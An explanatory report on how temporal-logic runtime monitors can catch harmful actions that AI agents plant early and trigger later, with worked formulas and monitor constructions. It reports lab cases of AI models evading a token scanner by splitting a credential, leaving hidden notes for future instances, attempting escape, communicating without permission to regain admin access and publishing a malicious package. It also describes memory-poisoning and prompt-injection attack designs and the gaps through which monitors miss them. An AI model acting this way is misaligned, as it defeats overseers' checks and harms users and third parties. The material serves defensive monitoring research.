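# Can temporal-logic monitors catch harmful actions that an AI agent sets up early and carries out later?

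## What is a runtime monitor, and what is a deferred harmful action?

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science concerned with checking a single run of a system against a precise rule, either during the run or afterwards from a log. The program that does the checking is called a monitor. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace (the ordered record of what the system did) and yields a verdict. Engineers first built monitors for ordinary software, and researchers now apply them to AI agents.

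A deferred harmful action is one that an agent sets up at one step and carries out at a later one, possibly days later and in a different session. Either step can look ordinary by itself, so checking one step at a time gives little evidence of harm. A rule about the order of steps may be enough to detect it. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules, so monitors that use it are a candidate for catching this kind of harm.

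### Agents and their traces

The agents in this report consist of a large language model, which generates text, and tools, which are functions the model can call to read a mailbox, run a command, write a file or move money. The model picks a tool, fills in the arguments, receives the result and picks the next tool. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's trace as the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The paper's monitors read only this trace, so they have no access to the model's internal reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives a reason for accepting this limit: the reasoning affects the outside world only through the tool calls.

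Each recorded step is an event, and a single event is seldom enough to identify harm. In examples from Kekatos and colleagues, a transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion is dangerous because nobody approved it. In both cases, the danger depends on what happened earlier in the trace.

Two older techniques also check whether a system obeys a rule. Model checking examines every run that a mathematical model of the system allows. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A runtime monitor examines whatever run actually happens, so its coverage is limited. Havelund and Roşu acknowledge in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* that a method that looks at single traces cannot prove a system correct. Even if the monitor finds no violation in one run, a later run may still break the rule. But a monitor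 left in place checks later runs too, and Leucker and Schallhart remark that one may think of this as "testing forever".

The main advantage of a runtime monitor for AI agents is that it needs no model of the agent. Model checking works best on systems with a limited number of states, and nobody has a usable model of that kind for a large language model. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that large language models are too opaque for formal verification before deployment to be practical, but that a monitor can still check their observable behaviour against a rule. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, reaches a similar judgement about verifying whole pipelines that contain a language model, and treats runtime verification as a complement to such proofs rather than a replacement.

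### A cleanup script

Suppose that a user asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent does four things in one session:

- e1: it fetches an outside web page with advice on cleaning up disks;
- e2: it writes a script, f, partly from that page;
- e3: it schedules f to run on Sunday;
- e4: it reports to the user that the job is done.

The session ends there. On Sunday the scheduler, an ordinary program that starts jobs at set times, runs f (e5), and f deletes the backups (e6).

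The planting step is e2, when the harmful lines enter a file that will outlast the session. After a dormant period of several days, the scheduler runs the file at e5, the trigger step, and the loss follows at e6. The example leaves open whether the agent meant any harm. It may have copied a bad command without noticing, or the page's owner may have put the command there for agents to copy. A monitor receives only the events, which are the same in every case.

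In a harmless version of this run, the user reads f and approves it between e2 and e3, and on Sunday f deletes only old logs. Everything else is identical: the agent fetches a page, writes a script from it, schedules the script and reports. A monitor that blocked scripts containing outside material, or scheduled deletions, would stop both runs, so a useful rule has to distinguish between them.

### Four words about time

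Formulas in temporal logic start from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an event. Here, write(f) is true of an event if the agent writes or rewrites the file f, run(f) if f starts to run, and approve(f) if the user approves f. Formulas combine predicates with the usual logical signs: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators that specify where in the trace a formula holds, relative to the current event. The example needs only four of them.

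- G p, "always p": p holds now and at every later event. The formula G ¬run(f) means that f never runs.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later event. The formula F run(f) means that f runs sooner or later.
- O p, "once p": p holds now or held at some earlier event. The formula O approve(f) means that the user has approved f at some point.
- p S q, "p since q": q holds now or held at some earlier event, and p has held at every event after that one, up to and including the present. The formula ¬write(f) S approve(f) means that the user has approved f and the agent has not written to it since.

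The first two come from Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which brought temporal logic into computer science. Pnueli wanted to prove things about programs such as operating systems, which aren't supposed to halt, so their correctness can't be described by a final output. An operating system should answer every request, and he could write that as G(p → Fq), which means that whenever p is true, q follows at some point. The philosophers' logic he adapted also had operators for the past, but he left them out because he found the future ones adequate for his proofs.

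For about two decades, people used LTL mostly to prove properties of simplified models of systems. Around 2001, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, applied it to real programs. Their paper *Monitoring Programs using Rewriting* (2001) describes Java PathExplorer, a tool that inserts code into a compiled Java program so that the program emits events as it runs. A separate observer, which can run on another computer, receives the events and checks them against LTL formulas. Havelund and Roşu credit two earlier tools as precedents, the commercial product Temporal Rover and the research tool MaC. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, the field took its name from a workshop held in 2001.

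Havelund and Roşu soon brought the past operators back, because many requirements are about events a monitor has already seen. *Efficient monitoring of safety properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2003) gives the example "every response should be preceded by a request". With past operators, the formula follows that sentence almost word for word. With only future operators, it becomes "it is not the case that there is no request until there is a response and no request". Adding past operators doesn't let LTL express anything new, but it can make formulas exponentially shorter. The paper's monitors check formulas of the form "always P", where P refers only to the present and the past.

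### The rule, and how it fares on the two runs

A rule for the cleanup script takes the same form:

G ∀f ((run(f) ∧ O write(f)) → (¬write(f) S approve(f)))

The sign ∀f means "for every file f". The rule requires that, at every event and for every file, if the file is starting to run and the agent has ever written it, then the user has approved it and the agent has not rewritten it since that approval. The ∀f ensures that the approval and the run concern the same file. Without it, the user's earlier approval of a different script would satisfy the rule.

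Checking the rule means working out its parts at each event. The table does this for the one file f.

| Event | run(f) | O write(f) | ¬write(f) S approve(f), harmful run | ¬write(f) S approve(f), twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1, fetch page | no | no | no | no |
| e2, write f | no | yes | no | no |
| user approves f (twin only) | no | yes | – | yes |
| e3, schedule f | no | yes | no | yes |
| e4, report | no | yes | no | yes |
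| e5, run f | yes | yes | no | yes |
| e6, delete | no | yes | no | yes |

The part before the arrow needs both run(f) and O write(f), so it is false everywhere except at e5. Where it is false the rule asks for nothing. At e5 it is true in both runs, and the part after the arrow has to be true as well. In the harmful run it is false, because the trace contains no approval, and the rule fails at e5, one event before the deletion. In the twin the approval is there and no write comes after it, so the rule holds. (While more events may still arrive, a monitor cannot declare a "never" rule finally satisfied, and many monitors therefore have a third verdict for "undecided".)

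The choice of S over O matters in a third version of the story. Suppose the user approves a harmless f, and on Friday the agent rewrites it with the harmful lines. On Sunday O approve(f) is still true, because the user once approved f, so a rule with O would let the script run. But ¬write(f) S approve(f) became false on Friday and stays false until the user approves the new version.

Kekatos and colleagues use the simpler operator in their general-purpose rule for destructive actions, which requires an approval at some earlier point. They replay the rule over STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks on agents. In one four-call attack, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion, and deletes. The software that prepares the trace discards the first two calls and classifies the third as an approval, so the monitor raises no alarm and misses the attack.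 The monitor applied the rule correctly, but the approval predicate was too easy to satisfy because it accepted one of the agent's own tool calls. In the cleanup example, approve(f) must therefore mean an act of the user that the agent cannot perform on the user's behalf.

The rule also has no predicate for deletion and does not check what f does. It uses approval as a proxy for safety. If the user approves the harmful script without reading it, the rule holds even though the backups are deleted. The rule is also violated when the agent writes a harmless script that nobody approves. The harmless twin passes only because the user approved its script.

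### Where a trace ends

Pnueli's formulas describe infinite runs, but an agent's session ends, so the formulas need an interpretation for finite traces. Havelund and Roşu supplied one in 2001, in which G p holds if p is true at every event in the trace, and F p holds if p is true at at least one event. Logicians call temporal logic with this kind of interpretation LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* shows that LTLf can express less than one might suppose.

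The change has some odd effects. For example, the formula F(G p ∨ G ¬p), where ∨ is "or", means that from some point on, p is either always true or always false. The formula is false on an endless trace in which p keeps flipping, but true on every finite trace, because p is either true or false at the last event and no events follow it.

A more practical effect is on rules that require a later action. One such rule is that the agent must report every job it schedules, written G(schedule(f) → F report(f)). After e3 a report is due, and e4 supplies it. If the session had stopped at e3, the rule would have been broken only because the session ended. The checker built by Xiao and colleagues likewise treats a contract as active while the response is outstanding, and as failed if the session closes without it. The rule for the cleanup script avoids this difficulty because its past operators determine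 whether its condition holds at each event from the trace so far.

It still requires deciding which events belong to one trace. Xiao and colleagues define one trace per session, which is natural for most agent tasks. Under that definition, the cleanup story yields two traces. The first contains e1 to e4, and the rule holds because f never runs in it. If the monitor opens a second trace on Sunday, that trace starts at e5. Now run(f) is true, but O write(f) is false because f was written in the first trace. The rule holds again, so the monitor reports no violation in either trace even though the backups are gone.

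Dropping the condition O write(f) would not help. The rule would then fail on both Sunday's trace and the twin's Sunday trace, because the user's approval is also in the earlier session. The two Sunday traces are identical up to and including e5, so no formula in any logic can tell them apart from those events alone. The verdicts in the table hold only if a single trace runs from e1 to e6, across the dormant period, and includes what the scheduler does after the agent has stopped.

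## How does harm come to be set up at one step and carried out at another?

In the cleanup story, the harmful lines are in a file. Preparations can also be in earlier steps of the same session, in memory or skills that a later session reads, or with another agent. A skill is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The location matters for monitoring because it determines which events the agent's own trace contains.

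| Where the preparation waits | Planting step in the trace | Trigger step in the trace | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the same session | Ordinary tool calls | The call that does the damage | No events, but the monitor must work out what the earlier calls changed |
| Memory or skills | Outside text arrives and the agent stores something | A user's request, then the harmful call | The write, if another program manages the memory; the read, if the memory loads automatically |
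| Code or scheduled jobs | The agent writes a file or schedules a job | Often none | The whole trigger step, if another program carries it out |
| Another agent | The first agent leaves a note or file | The second agent fetches and uses it | The other agent's half |

The gaps in the memory row come from how developers build assistants. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested an agent whose software puts the memory file into the prompt at the start of every session without a tool call, so a monitor that receives only the agent's tool calls gets no event for the read. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, included assistants in which a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to remember. The same monitor would get no event for the write in those assistants.

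Harm can also be set up inside the model itself, which leaves a monitor even less to observe. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that anyone who trains or modifies a model can build in a behaviour that stays dormant until some condition holds. Because this happens before the agent's first event, a monitor can observe only the trigger step. Matsuoka adds that someone else may supply the trigger.

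### An outsider, the agent itself, or an accident

An outsider usually reaches an agent through something the agent reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. The trace then contains the tool result that brought the instruction in, like e1 in the cleanup story. But an outsider who has taken over the user's account can type the request directly. The trace then contains an ordinary user message, and the request passes a rule that accepts user messages as authorisation.

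If the plan is the agent's own, the trace may contain no outside instruction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only at runtime. The model told the user why it did this, so a trace that included its messages would have contained the explanation. Without that explanation, the calls would have been the only evidence of what the model was doing.

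An accident can consist entirely of steps that the user requested. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug a connection, read the project's configuration file and save the main findings to memory. The agent also saves the passwords or keys in that file and reveals them when asked an innocent question in a later conversation, so the trace contains a read, a write and an answer.

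The origin of the harm therefore affects which rules can help. A rule against storing anything after reading an outside page would stop many injections, but it would miss a plan the agent formed without outside text. The approval rule for the cleanup script applies in both cases because it depends only on the user's approval. Researchers have mostly measured attacks by outsiders, and the evidence on agents' own plans comes mainly from laboratories' reports of particular incidents.

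### Harmless steps that add up

Sometimes harm comes from a combination of steps that would each be acceptable in other circumstances. In a three-call example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), the agent packs an important document into a ZIP archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then deletes all ZIP files to free up space. Deleting old archives can be ordinary housekeeping, but here it destroys the last copy of the document.

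All three calls are in one trace, so a rule with past operators can connect them:

G ∀x ∀z ((delete(z) ∧ O pack(x, z)) → ¬O delete(x))

This rule forbids the agent from deleting an archive z if it has packed a file x into z and has also deleted x. The predicates are difficult to evaluate because the final call in the example gives only the extension .zip, not the archive's name, so the software that prepares the events has to work out that the call covers z. The rule also misses an agent that deletes the archive before the original, which loses the document too.

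Li and colleagues built STAC's 483 cases with an automated process. One component proposes a chain of two to six tool calls, all harmless on their own except the last. Another runs the calls in the test environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes innocent-looking user requests that would lead to every call but the last. The agent under test receives these requests and calls as a past conversation. An attacking model then has up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call, while a judge model scores its progress. Across eight agents, the average attack success rate was 91.2%.

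That figure measures how readily agents take the last step, since they never chose the earlier ones. The attacker also writes in the user's place and knows the tools and data in advance. Attackers without this knowledge did substantially worse in a separate test. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* provides some evidence about the earlier steps. When harmful tasks were split into subtasks that looked benign, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 50% to 10%, and the agents still completed most of the tasks.

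### Instructions and false facts that persist

STAC's chains stay within one session. The Sleeper Attack benchmark, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, built to study harm across separate requests, gives the planting and trigger stages a formal definition. An interaction is everything the agent does in response to one user request. Let s(t) be the persistent state at interaction t, and let h(t) be the record of that interaction: the request, the state, and the agent's actions with their results. A function f then updates the state:

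s(t+1) = f(s(t), h(t))

Let U(h(t)) be 1 if the attacker's objective is achieved during interaction t, and 0 otherwise. In the planting stage, hostile text reaches the agent and f carries it into the next state, but U(h(t)) = 0. In the trigger stage, k interactions later, the retained text influences the agent's actions and U(h(t+k)) = 1. A monitor that looks for the harmful outcome won't find it in the planting interaction, and at most will find that the agent stored something.

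The benchmark includes three attack strategies. With a latent instruction, the stored text tells the agent to do something harmful when a suitable request arrives. An elicitation attack works the same way, but the stored text lacks some detail that the agent must first get from the user. With a corrupted fact, the agent does what the user asked but relies on false stored information.

Li and colleagues tested each strategy with three kinds of persistent state: memory, skills and the session's conversation history, which they count as persistent although it disappears when the session ends. A fourth, direct version puts the whole attack into one interaction. The benchmark has 474 base cases in four versions each, for a total of 1,896 instances. The table gives success rates averaged over seven models. A language model simulated the tools' outputs.

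| Strategy | Direct | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Elicitation | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

A model that resists an instruction on first reading may still follow it later. Models differ widely, though, which the averages don't show. For latent instructions, Gemini-3.1-Pro went from 6.2% in the direct version to 92.6% through skills, while Llama-3.3-70B went from 3.1% to zero.

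Rules about where a value came from can miss the elicitation cases. In one run, the user wanted to find coffee shops. The agent asked for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator, gave the collaborator access to the repository, and then listed the coffee shops. The user had supplied both values in the harmful call, so a rule that accepts any value from the user would have allowed it. In the corrupted-fact cases, even the agent's choice of tool is correct. One user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from a shop, and the agent used a product number that the attacker had supplied. To catch this, a monitor would have to trace the number back to the earlier interaction.

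Many runs ended with something in storage but no harm yet. For latent instructions in memory, agents called the memory-update tool in 84.1% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 32.4%. In 51.8% of runs, the agent updated memory but the attack did not succeed in that session. Li and colleagues then tested some of these failed attacks again in a fresh session, without injecting anything new. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the success rate among runs with a successful write rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for memory, but only from 27.2% to 28.6% for skills. A session that ends without harm is therefore weak evidence that nothing harmful is left in memory.

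A longer delay also gave limited protection. When Li and colleagues postponed the trigger for corrupted facts to as late as the 20th interaction, the success rate of attacks through the conversation history fell from 62.7% to 40.7%, but the rate for attacks through skills fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%. The attacks also worked outside the simulation, in the coding agent OpenCode with real file, database and web operations. There, attacks on two models succeeded about 40% of the time overall. The defences the team tried lowered success rates, but a substantial share of attacks still succeeded.

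The scoring method is close to a monitor. For each case, Li and colleagues wrote rules that check whether the target actions occur in the right order and with the right argument values, such as an attacker's email address. Independent reviewers agreed with the verdicts in 97 of 100 sampled cases. A trace can therefore be enough to recognise deferred harm when the rule's author knows what the attacker wants, but rules for a monitor in ordinary use have to be written without that knowledge.

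### Between storing and acting

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, separated storing an instruction from acting on it more sharply by spreading an attack over four sessions and erasing the conversation history between them. In the first session, the agent looks up compliance rules in a document collection and saves what it finds, including an attacker's rule about forwarding emails. The next two sessions involve unrelated work. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review the saved rules and draft a status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker's address, or sends the contents of a sensitive document to anyone else without authorisation.

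Leong tested 29 hosted versions of models from three vendors. Seven leaked in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more leaked in some. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, so they sent hardly any emails and the stored rule had little opportunity to take effect. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, they leaked in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively.

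The attack can also succeed without the stored copy. When Leong removed the tool for recalling memories, the attack stopped working on eight of nine open-weight models. But in a further test, three other models searched the document collection again and reconstructed the attacker's rule from it, with success rates between 32.5% and 97.5%. A temporal rule that connects only the memory write to the later email would miss this route, even though the trace contains the new document search. Leong's tools were simulated, and the collection held three documents, two of them malicious, so the rates do not estimate how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

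Pulipaka and colleagues studied how an attack stored in an AI assistant's memory is later used. The attacker hides text in a document to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for where to upload files. When the models controlled their own memory, the success rate for planting memories intended to change an agent's actions ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4.

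The outcome depended mostly on the topic of the later request. If it was related to the false memory, a separate memory manager retrieved the memory in 94–98% of cases, and agents that had it in their context acted on it in 60–89%. For unrelated requests, the figures were 13–18% and 6–17%. Across all stages, agents took the attacker's intended action in 3–66% of related cases, depending on the model, and in no more than 5% of unrelated ones. The trigger can therefore be a normal request on a related subject, without a code word or any other distinctive event that a predicate could detect.

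The team also repeated some of its successful attacks by hand on public web assistants. Both ChatGPT and Claude stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the team chose attacks that had already worked, the result shows that the weakness exists in deployed products but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### Jobs that start without the user

In all these memory experiments, the user makes a request before the harm occurs. Personal agents can also start work on a timer, and according to *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), such runs commonly use the same persistent state as ordinary conversations. In the agent that Xu and colleagues tested, a timer starts a run every 30 minutes by default, with an instruction to carry out the tasks in a file that the agent maintains. The trace of such a run contains no user request, only the reading of the task file and any calls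 that follow, which look the same as those for a legitimate task.

Xu and colleagues tested 30 attacks through this task file and 36 through the memory file. GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's task in 3.3% of the task-file cases, and Qwen3-235B did so in 93.3%. The researchers gave each stored task five chances to take effect, each with a fresh agent, and no model's success rate fell by more than seven percentage points between the first and the last. They attribute this to the files staying the same, so that every round starts from nearly the same input. In another test, they told three models that they could edit the files and challenge suspicious entries, but none removed or changed an entry at the later steps.

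The cleanup script involves the agent even less, because on Sunday the scheduler runs it without any language model. Configuration files can have a similar effect. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code that let a malicious repository run commands during startup, before the user was asked whether to trust the repository. A trace that starts with the user's first message would miss those commands. The paper also warns that deleting a malicious skill often leaves its changes to memory and configuration in place.

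### What laboratories have reported

In tests run by AI laboratories, agents have left things for later use, sometimes because the test encouraged it. Willison's *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic's 2025 report that an early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes to future instances of itself. The testers' prompts had invited such behaviour, and the testers judged that the attempts would probably not have worked. According to another passage Willison quotes from the same document, the model generally continued an attempt to escape Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already started one.

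In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test exchanged notes and files through a shared software store, although they had no permission to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 participating agents and describe how the one that started the main message board passed its research to a successor. OpenAI adds in its technical report that agents from a different model, in a separate run, later found key material and code that earlier activity had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator access. Each agent's trace would contain only its own part of such a sequence. OpenAI also found a harmful software image that one run had planted under a trusted name, but no evidence that any other run had used it.

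Agents have also left code for people outside the laboratory. Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration gave a Claude model access to the open internet during a test that the model had been told was a simulation. AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* lists a malicious package that the model reportedly published and that compromised a real security company. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that an agent in one of its tests had proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. If someone installs such a package or accepts such a change, the trigger step happens on a machine whose events the agent's monitor never receives. Matsuoka's review, which covers evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no public case in which dormant preparation led to coordinated destruction across many systems.

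## How is a temporal rule turned into a program that watches a trace?

An agent may write a script that runs on a later day. To connect the two events, a monitor has to keep some information about the first until the second arrives. Practical monitors store a summary of the past and update it as events arrive, because re-evaluating the rule over the whole stored trace at every event would take longer each time. The summary can be a few bits, a rewritten formula, the state of an automaton, or sets of objects.

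### One bit per past operator

The rule for the cleanup script uses the past operators O and S. The value of either operator at the current event depends only on that event and on the operator's value one event earlier. With "before" for the earlier value and "now" for the current one, the updates are:

now(O p) = p ∨ before(O p)

now(p S q) = q ∨ (p ∧ before(p S q))

The first line means that p has happened at some point if it is happening now or had already happened by the previous step. The second means that "p since q" holds if q is true now, or if "p since q" held at the previous step and p is still true.

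Havelund and Roşu wrote a generator that turns any past-time formula into a program based on such equations. The generator numbers every subformula (every part of the formula that is itself a formula), giving smaller parts higher numbers than the parts that contain them. The program has two arrays of bits, one for the previous event and one for the current event. At each event it works from the highest number down, so it evaluates each part before the larger parts that contain it. If the bit for the whole formula is 0, the program reports a violation. It then copies the current array over the previous one and waits for the next event.

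For a single file f, the monitor checks this condition at every event: (run(f) ∧ O write(f)) → (¬write(f) S approve(f)). Let A be the bit for O write(f) and B the bit for ¬write(f) S approve(f), both starting at 0. The table shows each update, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A has the same values in the harmful run and in its harmless twin.

| Event | A = write ∨ old A | B = approve ∨ (¬write ∧ old B), harmful run | B, twin | Condition |
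|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1, fetch page | 0 ∨ 0 = 0 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) = 0 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) = 0 | holds in both |
| e2, write f | 1 ∨ 0 = 1 | 0 ∨ (0 ∧ 0) = 0 | 0 ∨ (0 ∧ 0) = 0 | holds in both |
| user approves f (twin only) | 0 ∨ 1 = 1 | – | 1 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) = 1 | holds |
| e3, schedule f | 0 ∨ 1 = 1 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) = 0 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 1) = 1 | holds in both |
| e4, report | 0 ∨ 1 = 1 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) = 0 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 1) = 1 | holds in both |
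| e5, run f | 0 ∨ 1 = 1 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) = 0 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 1) = 1 | fails in the harmful run |

The formula has eight distinct subformulas, so the two arrays take 16 bits. Havelund and Roşu point out that the program needs only one bit per temporal operator from the previous event, which here means A and B. The work per event is proportional to the length of the formula, and neither that work nor the memory grows with the length of the trace. In their analysis, evaluating the predicates takes the most computation. For an agent, that would include deciding whether an event counts as approve(f).

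A dormant period therefore requires no extra computation or memory from this monitor. It makes no updates between e4 and e5, and it keeps the same two bits whether the script runs after a minute or a year. If other sessions take place in between, the monitor makes one ordinary update for each of their events.

The bits also let a monitor work across separate sessions. If the monitor saves A and B when the first session ends and loads them on Sunday, it reaches the same verdict at e5 as a monitor with one continuous trace. A monitor first installed after e2 would have no saved bits to load and would miss the violation. Havelund and Roşu had to assume a past for systems that were already running, and their "best guess" was that nothing had changed before the first observed event. That guess would be unsafe for an agent whose disk already holds scripts from earlier sessions.

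### Rewriting the rule after each event

Formula progression uses a formula as the summary. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The technique comes from automated planning, where *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) guides the search for a plan with temporal formulas. *Rewriting-Based Techniques for Runtime Verification* (Rosu and Havelund, 2005) studies rewriting as a way to monitor future-time formulas.

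The cleanup rule can also be written with future operators. It needs one new operator, p W q ("p weak until q"), which means that p holds at every event before the first one where q holds, or for ever if q never holds. For the fixed file f:

D = ¬run(f) W approve(f)

R = G(write(f) → D)

Under R, whenever the agent writes f, the file must not run until the user has approved it. R agrees with the earlier rule as long as no write event is also an approval or a run.

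To rewrite a formula, the monitor replaces each predicate that concerns the current event with true or false. If p′ and q′ are the rewritten forms of p and q, then G p becomes p′ ∧ G p, and p W q becomes q′ ∨ (p′ ∧ (p W q)). Three steps of the harmful run look like this:

- At e2, the agent writes f. The part write(f) → D now requires D, which stays as it is because f is neither running nor approved. The new formula is D ∧ R.
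- At e3, the agent schedules f. This is not a write, a run or an approval, so the formula remains D ∧ R. The same happens at e4.
- At e5, f runs without approval. D becomes false ∨ (false ∧ D), which is false, so the whole formula is false and the monitor reports a violation.

Only the extra D remains from the planting step. In the twin, the user's approval turns D into true, which leaves only R, and the run at e5 changes nothing.

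Progression can report a violation late because the monitor waits until the formula simplifies to false and does not normally check whether the remaining formula can still be satisfied. Suppose an agent must send the user a report about f, but another part of the same rule now forbids any such report. The remaining formula contains F report(f) ∧ G ¬report(f), which no continuation can satisfy. Yet any event other than a report leaves these two parts unchanged, so the monitor gives no verdict until the agent sends the report or the session ends. Checking satisfiability at every event would remove the delay but can take a lot of computation. The cleanup rule doesn't have this problem, since D becomes false as soon as f runs.

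The remaining formula can also grow. If the agent writes f twice without an approval, the result is D ∧ D ∧ R, and the monitor has to simplify D ∧ D to D. Even with simplification, monitoring can take a lot of time and memory in the worst case. In *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues derived upper bounds on both for their rule-based monitor, and these bounds are exponential in the size of the original formula.

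Measured checking times for agents are short. ContrAgent, the checker built by Xiao and colleagues, uses progression before each tool call, and its work per event does not depend on the length of the trace. On a laptop, the median check took about 0.1 milliseconds on customer-service tasks with 38 to 65 rules loaded. On the slowest of their benchmarks, with 43 rules, the median was about 0.6 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took less than 1.4 milliseconds. These times include evaluating the predicates. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for the tool.

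Once a formula has become false, it stays false, so if a blocked call remained in the trace, the monitor would report violations for the rest of the session. ContrAgent therefore removes a rejected call from the trace before it checks the agent's next proposed call.

### Compiling the rule into an automaton

An automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each kind of event. For R, three states are enough:

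| Current state | write(f) | approve(f) | run(f) | Any other event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Unapproved | Clear | Clear | Clear | undecided |
| Unapproved | Unapproved | Clear | Broken | Unapproved | undecided |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | violated |

In the harmful run, the monitor moves from Clear to Unapproved at e2 and to Broken at e5. In the twin, the approval returns it to Clear before f runs. For each event, the monitor evaluates the predicates and does one table lookup. It stores only the table and its current state. The automaton also makes fewer distinctions than the two bits, which separate a file that the agent never wrote from one that the user has approved. Both files are Clear in the automaton because the rule treats them alike.

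Anyone could write this small table by hand. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a procedure that produces one for any LTL formula φ:

1. Build one automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying φ, and another that accepts exactly those satisfying ¬φ.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which it could still accept some infinite trace, and discard the others.
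3. Make both automata deterministic, so that each prefix (the part of a trace seen so far) leads to exactly one state.
4. Run the two side by side. If the automaton for φ has no way to continue, report "violated". If the one for ¬φ has no way to continue, report "satisfied". Otherwise report "undecided".
5. Merge states that always lead to the same verdicts, which gives the smallest possible monitor of this kind.

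Because the second step accounts for every possible continuation, the monitor reports a violation at the first event that makes it unavoidable. It would flag the contradictory demands about the missing report at once. Bauer and colleagues compare this with methods that look for violations by following a formula's written form. For example, G(p ∨ F false) means the same as G p, since "false" can never become true. When p fails, their monitor reports the violation immediately, while a method that follows the written form never finds it.

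This procedure can produce a very large monitor. Each state of the automata in the first step records which parts of the formula still need to come true, and n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. These automata may also allow several next states for the same event. To make them deterministic, the procedure replaces single states with sets of states, and N states have 2^N sets. The final monitor can therefore have on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. Some formulas require a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size, so no other way of constructing a deterministic monitor can avoid the worst case.

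Rules that people write in practice tend to need much smaller monitors. Bauer and colleagues tried 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real software specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor was a single undecided state, because no finite prefix could settle the formula. For the other 54, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. They also describe how a monitor can avoid the second exponential step by keeping the set of states it could currently be in and computing the next set when an event arrives. This saves memory but takes more work per event.

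Formulas interpreted on finite traces (LTLf) have simpler automata. After each event, the automaton is in an accepting state if the trace so far, taken as complete, satisfies the formula. A monitor can report a violation once no accepting state is reachable. The automaton's worst-case size is still doubly exponential for LTLf in general, but it is only singly exponential for formulas that use past operators alone, as Brunello, Geatti and colleagues note in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (2026).

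Brunello and colleagues mainly asked when a monitor can evaluate the formula directly on the trace instead of using an automaton. Direct evaluation takes time proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the length of the formula, but, like progression, it may miss a violation that is already unavoidable. They prove that this cannot happen on finite traces for rules of the form "always P", where P uses only past operators. The cleanup rule for a fixed file has this form, so the two-bit monitor, which evaluates the rule directly without rereading the trace, reports violations as early as an automaton would.

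The guarantee can fail on endless traces. For example, a rule might forbid any event immediately after p. Every endless trace containing p breaks this rule, so an automaton reports a violation as soon as p happens. Direct evaluation reports it one event later, when the forbidden event arrives. Brunello and colleagues give an algorithm that detects whether an "always P" rule can have such a delay. The algorithm needs memory polynomial in the length of the rule, whereas the known method for LTL in general needs exponential memory.

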